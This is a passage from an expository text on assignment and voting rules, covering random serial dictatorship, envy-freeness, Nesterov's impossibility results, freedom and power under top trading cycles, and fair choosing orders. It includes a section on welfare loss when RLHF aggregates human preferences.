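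If Ann doesn't investigate, she keeps k, which is worth 4 to her on average. If she investigates and finds that k is worth nothing to her, she will offer to exchange, but Ben will agree only half the time. Her expected payoff is

½ × 8 + ½ × (½ × 2 + ½ × 0) − 0.8 = 3.7.

She therefore keeps k without investigating, and Ben is left with g.

Now suppose Ann simply chooses first. If she investigates, she can take g whenever k turns out to be worthless, so her expected payoff is

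½ × 8 + ½ × 2 − 0.8 = 4.2.

Ben gets k half the time, which raises his expected payoff to ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3.

| Procedure | Does Ann investigate? | Ann's expected payoff | Ben's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange by agreement | No | 4 | 2 |
| Ann chooses first | Yes | 4.2 | 3 |

Letting one person decide alone makes both of them better off.

The same article proves that for any strategy-proof, non-bossy rule other than a serial dictatorship, there is some problem with costly learning in which a serial dictatorship is at least as good for everyone in expectation and better for someone. The order in which people choose may have to depend on earlier choices. A strategy-proof, non-bossy rule never improves on a serial dictatorship in this way. The proof assumes that people's values are independent. Otherwise Ben might learn something about k from Ann's choice, or prefer to let a better-informed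 person choose for him.

People should also investigate in turn where that is practical. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat choose in that order among three houses. One house is equally likely to be worth 8 or 0 to each of them, and the other two are worth 5 and 2 to everyone. Learning the uncertain house's value costs 0.1. If all three must submit rankings at once, Ann and Ben both investigate it. If Ben can wait until Ann has chosen, he saves the 0.1 whenever she takes the uncertain house.

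### Measuring the loss from random dictatorship

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, examine how similar people's preferences must be for random dictatorship to do well. They study AI systems whose decisions affect many people, such as a program that chooses which of two patients receives a kidney. In their model, each person values an option as a weighted sum of its features, using their own weights. For each choice, random dictatorship picks the option that a randomly drawn person prefers. The researchers measure welfare as the gain over tossing a coin between the two options.

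In the worst case, random dictatorship achieves almost none of the possible gain. In a particular choice, it can even do worse than a coin toss. Suppose 99 people each prefer A by 1 unit and one person prefers B by 200. B is better in total, but random dictatorship selects A 99% of the time, while a coin toss would select it 50% of the time.

Such losses require preferences that differ widely. Let θᵢ be the list of person i's weights, θ̄ the average list and βᵢ person i's chance of deciding. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that

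loss ≤ D × (β₁‖θ₁ − θ̄‖ + … + βₙ‖θₙ − θ̄‖),

where ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖ is the distance between a person's weights and the average, and D measures how much the system's possible policies can differ. The argument resembles the one about distances. The policy that person i likes best is at least as good for i as the policy with the greatest total welfare. It can be worse for the group only to the extent that i's weights differ from the average.

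They then used people's actual choices in four datasets to estimate the loss. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a choice, so it is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they split evenly.

| Choices | Majority margin | Share of the best possible gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient receives a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Which answer from a language model is better | 0.60 | 26.0% |
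| Which organisation receives donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Whom a vehicle should spare in an accident | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss is smaller where people agree more, though four datasets are too few to establish a precise relationship. Suppose 80% of people take one side of every choice and everyone has the same amount at stake, so the margin is 0.6. The best policy always follows the majority, a gain of 50 percentage points over a coin toss. The lottery follows the majority 80% of the time, a gain of only 30 points, so it loses 40% of the possible gain. For a majority of any size, the loss in this case would be one minus the margin. All four measured losses are smaller than this benchmark, which means people agreed more on the choices where their average preference was stronger.

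The results also bear on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training AI models on people's comparisons of answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that in their model, if training and use involve the same mix of questions, the trained system gives everyone the same expected welfare as copying a randomly drawn contributor on each question. This amounts to a random dictatorship if contributors' answers always match their preferences and each contributor's weight stays the same across questions.

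Strategy-proofness alone does not require the measured losses. Because everyone's preferences are weighted sums, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extensions to lotteries do not apply, and the group can settle each choice by a separate majority vote without giving anyone a reason to lie. In the benchmark case, majority voting would achieve the full possible gain.

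## What dictatorial rules cost in fairness

Even when a dictator chooses what is best for the whole group, the other members can object that one person should not have decided alone. People have several objections of this kind, and a rule that addresses one may not address the others.

### Separate complaints

A rule that is not anonymous treats voters unequally. Even under an anonymous rule such as majority voting, voters can have unequal influence on a particular result. If a committee of three splits two to one, either member of the majority could have reversed the result by voting the other way, but the third member could not.

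Ann envies Ben if she would rather have what he gets, so envy arises only when people receive different things. Her envy is justified if she also has a stronger claim to it, such as legal priority at the school that gave him a place. A rule can also be unfair to a majority that a few people can overrule, or to a minority that never wins.

The table shows when these complaints apply. Both lotteries give everyone the same chance, and the last column concerns objects that people receive separately.

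| Complaint | Fixed dictator | Dictator drawn by lot | Random choosing order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | Always | Never | Never |
| Unequal influence | Always | After the draw | After the draw |
| Envy | No, the outcome is shared | No, the outcome is shared | Before and after the draw |
| Ignoring priorities | Unless priority picks the dictator | Yes | Yes |
| Neglecting a majority or minority | Possibly in every decision | In single decisions | No shared decision |

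Suppose a club of 100 is split into camps of 60 and 40 that disagree about every decision. Over ten decisions, the smaller camp wins none under majority voting and all ten under a fixed dictator from its own side. If the club instead draws a dictator at random from all its members for each decision, the smaller camp wins four on average and has less than a 1% chance of winning none. But each decision then has a 40% chance of going against the majority.

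### Before the draw and after it

Suppose Ann and Ben inherit four equally valuable paintings. They could toss a coin for all four, or take two each. Both methods give each of them two paintings on average, so neither has reason to envy the other beforehand. But after a coin toss, one has all four paintings and the other has none. Aziz et al. make the same point in *Ex-Ante and Ex-Post Fairness in Resource Allocation* about giving everything to one person chosen at random.

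With a single painting, the coin toss is the best they can do unless they can use money or share it. Rooms often raise the same problem, because if everyone likes the same room best, the others will envy whoever gets it. Nesterov (2014), in *Fairness and Efficiency in a Random Assignment*, therefore compares people's chances instead of their final rooms. As with ordinal efficiency, one lottery counts as at least as good as another for Ann if, for every k, it gives her at least as high a chance of getting one of her top k rooms.

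| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | Each person's lottery is at least as good for them as anyone else's |
| Weak envy-freeness | Nobody else's lottery is at least as good for them as their own and also different |
| Equal treatment of equals | People with identical rankings have identical chances |
| Equal division lower bound | Each person's lottery is at least as good for them as an equal chance of every room |

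A fixed choosing order fails all four conditions when everyone has the same ranking, because the last person is certain to get the worst room. Random serial dictatorship always meets the last three. For example, it meets the equal division lower bound because each person is equally likely to choose first, second and so on, and whoever chooses kth gets at least their kth choice.

Nesterov considers weak envy-freeness a reasonable minimum in practice. If a school lottery violated it, a family could use the submitted rankings and the odds to prove that another child had a better lottery, without having to show how strongly it preferred one school to another.

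### Envy under a random order

Random serial dictatorship is not envy-free, though it is easy to assume that it is, because everyone is equally likely to have each place in the order and nobody can gain by copying another person's ranking. Until recently, Wikipedia's article on the mechanism made this mistake, as Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free*. Bogomolnaia and Moulin found a counterexample with three people in 2001. The table gives each person's chances in an example of this kind.

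| Person | Ranking | Room a | Room b | Room c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | abc | 5/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Ben | bac | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Cat | bca | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose Ben values b at 1, a at 0.9 and c at 0. He then values his own lottery at 0.65 and Ann's at 0.75. He envies her whenever he values a more than three quarters as much as b.

Ann's chances are good because nobody else ranks a first, while Ben has to compete with Cat for b. Copying Ann's ranking would not help Ben, because he would then compete with Ann for a and still get c a third of the time. Strategy-proofness only requires that Ben can't improve his own chances by lying, not that his chances be as good as Ann's.

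Connor and colleagues measure Ben's envy by dividing the value he places on Ann's lottery by the value he places on his own. This ratio approaches 5/4 in the example as the value of a approaches that of b, and it can never exceed 2. Each order in which Ben precedes Ann can be paired with the order in which they swap places. In the first order, Ben chooses before Ann, so he likes his room at least as much as hers. In the second, Ann chooses from the same rooms Ben had in the first, so her room can't be better for him than the one he took. For each pair of orders, Ann's two rooms together are therefore worth at most twice as much to Ben as his room in the first order alone.

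The true limit is √2, or about 1.41, and *Breaking the Envy Cycle* (2023) gives examples that come arbitrarily close to it. The paper considers a large group in which Ann and Ben want only rooms a and b. They value the two almost equally, but Ann slightly prefers a and Ben slightly prefers b. Everyone else most wants one of a set of popular rooms, which make up about 41% of the total, and likes b next best.

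Once the popular rooms are gone, someone takes b. If neither Ann nor Ben has chosen by then, only the first of them to choose gets a. But if Ben chose early and Ann chooses late, a is still free for her. Ann therefore gets one of the two rooms with probability about 0.83, and Ben with probability about 0.59. Connor and colleagues prove that the ratio of two such probabilities never exceeds √2 if each person wants only one object.

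They also study people who take one object per round until none remain, as in a sports draft. If a collection is worth the sum of its objects' values, drawing a new order for each round keeps the limit at √2. Using the same order throughout raises it to somewhere between 1.5 and 1.71. These figures assume that people always take their favourite remaining object, although they can gain by leaving it for a later round.

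### Nesterov's impossibility results

Envy like that in the example can arise under any strategy-proof rule that always produces an efficient assignment after the draw, not just random serial dictatorship. Nesterov proves this for three or more people, assuming that there are as many objects as people, each person gets exactly one, people may have any strict ranking, and no money changes hands.

An example with the same three people shows why. Ann ranks the rooms abc, Ben bac and Cat bca. Suppose a rule is envy-free and always produces efficient assignments.

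Ann never gets b, because she and whoever had a would both gladly trade. Ben and Cat must therefore each get b with probability 1/2, or the one with the smaller chance could envy the other. Cat never gets a, her last choice, because Ann would trade either of the other rooms for it. So Cat gets c with probability 1/2. Ann and Ben, who both rank c last, must split the other half equally, getting c with probability 1/4 each, or the one with the larger chance could envy the other. Ann therefore gets a with probability 3/4.

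If Ann falsely reports bac, all three reports rank b first, so each person gets b with probability 1/3. Cat still never gets a, because if she did, whoever had c would trade with her. She therefore gets c with probability 2/3, and Ann and Ben split the remaining 1/3 chance of c equally. Ann's lie lowers her chance of getting c, her last choice, from 1/4 to 1/6, so she gains if she likes b almost as much as a.

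These odds rewarded Ann's lie under probabilistic serial, the rule in which people eat shares of rooms. The proof shows that any other efficient, envy-free rule would have to give her the same odds. Random serial dictatorship removes her reason to lie by giving her a 1/6 chance of c when she is honest, but Ben then has a 1/3 chance of c and a reason to envy her.

Similar conflicts arise under the stricter standard of ordinal efficiency.

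| Efficiency required of a strategy-proof rule | Fairness it then can't guarantee | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| After every draw | Envy-freeness | 3 or more |
| Ordinal | Weak envy-freeness | 4 or more |
| Ordinal | Equal division lower bound | 4 or more |
| Ordinal | Equal treatment of equals | 4 or more |

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved the last result, and Nesterov proved the others. Together, these results explain why random serial dictatorship is hard to improve on. It is strategy-proof, efficient after every draw and weakly envy-free, but no strategy-proof rule can satisfy the stricter version of efficiency or envy-freeness without losing the other property.

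An organiser can get envy-freeness by giving up strategy-proofness or by ignoring people's rankings. *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (2026) describes the usual choice as one between random serial dictatorship, which is strategy-proof, and probabilistic serial, which is envy-free. Equal division, which gives everyone an equal chance of every room, has both properties but ignores the rankings. According to Nesterov, Japan assigns teachers to its schools abroad without regard to their preferences. *Strategy-proof and Envy-free Mechanisms for House Allocation* (2020) reports that equal division was the only known rule with both properties and considers whether a more efficient one exists.

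The conflicts also depend on which rankings people may have. *A Note on the Assignment Problem with Uniform Preferences* (2014) mentions a narrower set of preferences under which probabilistic serial is strategy-proof and random serial dictatorship is envy-free. In large markets with many copies of each object, such as places at the same school, the conflicts become weaker because one person's report hardly affects anyone's chances.

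### Freedom and power

Basteck and Lojkine use menus to measure how much say people have, which comparing rooms or chances does not measure. They call a person's menu of outcomes for themselves "freedom" and their menu of outcomes for other people "power".

Suppose Ann chooses a room first, Ben second and Cat third, and both Ben and Cat prefer a to b and b to c. Ann can take any of the three rooms, so her freedom is three. Her choice leaves Ben and Cat with b and c, with a and c, or with a and b, so her power over the two of them together is also three. Her power over Ben alone is only two, because he gets either a or b. Ann affects Ben simply by choosing the room she wants, so power in this sense does not involve threats or any wish to control others.

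Any efficient, strategy-proof rule that does not use chance gives some people more choice than others when everyone has the same ranking. Suppose all three people rank room a first, b second and c third. The person who gets b can't have a on the menu, or they would gain by lying. But c must be on their menu. If they ranked c first and still got b, they and whoever had c would both prefer to swap, so the assignment would not be efficient. By the same reasoning, the person who gets a can choose any room, and the person who gets c has no choice. With n people, the menus contain n items, n − 1 items and so on down to one.

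A designer can't increase average freedom either. Basteck and Lojkine assume that all rankings are equally likely and independent, in which case every efficient rule that also resists manipulation by groups gives people an average of (n + 1)/2 items on their menus, or two when there are three rooms. With a random choosing order, everyone has this same expected menu size before the draw, but afterwards the first person can choose from n items and the last has only one.

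Rules that don't use chance differ in who has freedom and when. Suppose Ann owns room a, Ben owns room b and Cat owns room c, and they exchange rooms through top trading cycles. Ben ranks the rooms a, c, b, and Cat ranks them a, b, c. The table compares the room Cat gets with the one she would get if Ann chose first, Ben second and Cat last.

| Ann's favourite | Cat's room under top trading cycles | Cat's room when choosing in turn |
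|---|---|---|
| a | b | b |
| b | c | c |
| c | a | b |

Under top trading cycles, Ann's choice can give Cat any of the three rooms. If Ann keeps a, Ben and Cat trade, and Cat gets b. If Ann wants b, she trades with Ben, and Cat stays in c. If Ann wants c, she trades with Cat, who gets a. When the three choose in turn instead, Ann can only affect whether Cat gets b or c.

Basteck and Lojkine prove that this contrast is general among efficient rules that resist manipulation by groups, when there are at least four people. Top trading cycles, with each person initially owning one object, is the only such rule under which each person can choose any object, given some combination of the others' reports. But it is also the only such rule under which, for any two people, some reports let the first determine which of all the objects the second receives.

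In a bipolar serial dictatorship, one or two people own everything at first. They take what they want from their own objects or trade with each other, and everyone else then chooses in a fixed order. Of the rules compared, only these prevent anyone from ever moving another person between more than two objects. But the hierarchy is fixed, and the third person never has a full menu, whatever the others want. So no rule in the comparison can give everyone the possibility of a full menu and also keep each person's power over every other person this small.

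In top trading cycles, people get their power from what they own. Basteck and Lojkine compare those who trade early to the richest participants in a market, whose possessions are worth the most to others. If the organiser assigned the initial objects by lottery, those advantages are as arbitrary as an early place in a choosing order.

### Compensating late choosers

When there are more objects than people, an organiser can set quotas that let late choosers take more objects. Bouveret, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) study how to set these quotas in *Constrained Serial Dictatorships can be Fair*. They estimate each object's value from its rank, assume a probability for each set of rankings, and look for the quotas that give the worst-off person the highest expected value.

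Suppose Ann and Ben divide five objects. Each values a favourite at 50 points and the others at 10, 4, 2 and 1, and their rankings are independent and random. If Ann takes her favourite and leaves four objects for Ben, she gets 50 points and he expects 53.6. If she took her top two, she would get 60 and he would expect 40.2, so the first division is fairer in expected points.

These are serial-quota rules, so nobody has a reason to lie about their preferences. More objects leave more room for compensation. Bouveret and colleagues show that if rankings are random and each step down a ranking lowers an object's value by one point, people's expected shares of the total value approach equality as the number of objects grows.

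The guarantee holds only on average and only if the assumptions are right. If Ann and Ben turn out to have the same ranking, Ann still gets 50 points but Ben gets 17. Fairness also depends on the standard used to set the quotas, since quotas that maximise the total expected value can give the first chooser more objects than anyone else. Using quotas also means giving up Pareto efficiency, and they can't help when each person must receive exactly one object.

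### Putting priorities into the order

A school may have to favour children who live nearby or have a sibling there. No rule can always be efficient and free of justified envy, so an organiser who wants to keep serial dictatorship can only try to reduce the number of cases of justified envy. Hamdan (2026), in *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair*, asks which choosing order reduces that number most.

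Suppose three schools have one place each, with the following priorities.

| School | Highest priority | Second | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Ann | Ben | Cat |
| b | Ben | Cat | Ann |
| c | Ann | Cat | Ben |

Suppose all three children rank the schools the same way, but the organiser doesn't know their ranking and considers every ranking equally likely. Each child then envies everyone who chose earlier, but the envy is justified only where the order of choice conflicts with the schools' priorities. If Ann chooses first, Ben second and Cat third, there are three such conflicts: school b puts both Ben and Cat above Ann, and school c puts Cat above Ben. Each conflict produces a justified complaint if the earlier child takes that school, which happens with probability 1/3. The expected number of complaints is therefore 1. It would be 1.5 with a random order and 2 with the reverse order.

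Hamdan proves that under these assumptions, the best order is always a Kemeny ranking, a ranking that disagrees with the schools on as few pairs of children as possible. If tastes are independent or schools have several places, the best order gives more weight to disagreements that are more likely to cause justified envy. For example, when n children have independent, random tastes and each school has one place, the second chooser envies the first with probability 1/n, while the last chooser envies the one before with probability 1/2.

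Serial dictatorship remains strategy-proof and efficient because the order depends only on the priorities, which the law sets and families cannot alter. If the order also depended on the children's rankings, they might lie to get an earlier turn. But ignoring the rankings can make the outcome unfair. If b is the most popular school, Ann takes the place there although both Ben and Cat have higher priority. An organiser who knew the shared ranking in advance could avoid all justified envy by letting Ben choose first and continuing in the same way.

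Finding a Kemeny ranking can take too much computation when there are many children. Under the assumptions of the example, ordering the children by Borda scores produces at most five times as many expected complaints as the best order, and ordering them by how many others they beat in pairwise majority comparisons produces at most four times as many. An order based on priorities also gives up equal treatment, since two children with identical tastes can have very different chances. Where schools have no priorities, every order is equally good by Hamdan's measure, and choosing one at random gives random serial dictatorship.

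### Whether an equal lottery is enough

The best argument for an equal lottery is that somebody may have to lose under any rule. When three people with equal claims want the same room, an efficient assignment will disappoint two of them. A draw at least ensures that nobody loses because of favouritism. Nesterov regards his impossibility results as support for random serial dictatorship when strategy-proofness is very important, since they rule out the obvious ways to make it fairer.

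This argument works only when the inequality is unavoidable. Ann and Ben have equal chances whether they toss a coin for all four paintings or take two each, so equal chances can't justify leaving one of them with nothing. They also can't justify the earlier draw between Ann's and Ben's favourites, when each valued a compromise at 0.9. The loser can reasonably object that the compromise would have spared them almost the entire loss and left the winner nearly as well off. A lottery is also a poor answer to a family whose child had legal priority at a school but lost the place to a child without it.

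It is difficult to require a defensible result because the organiser may need to know how much people care, and people would have a reason to exaggerate if reporting strong feelings earned them better results. Quotas and priority-based orders avoid this by relying on facts that participants can't change with their reports, such as the number of objects and the legal priorities. They can therefore correct inequalities that the organiser can foresee, but not those that appear only when people report their preferences.
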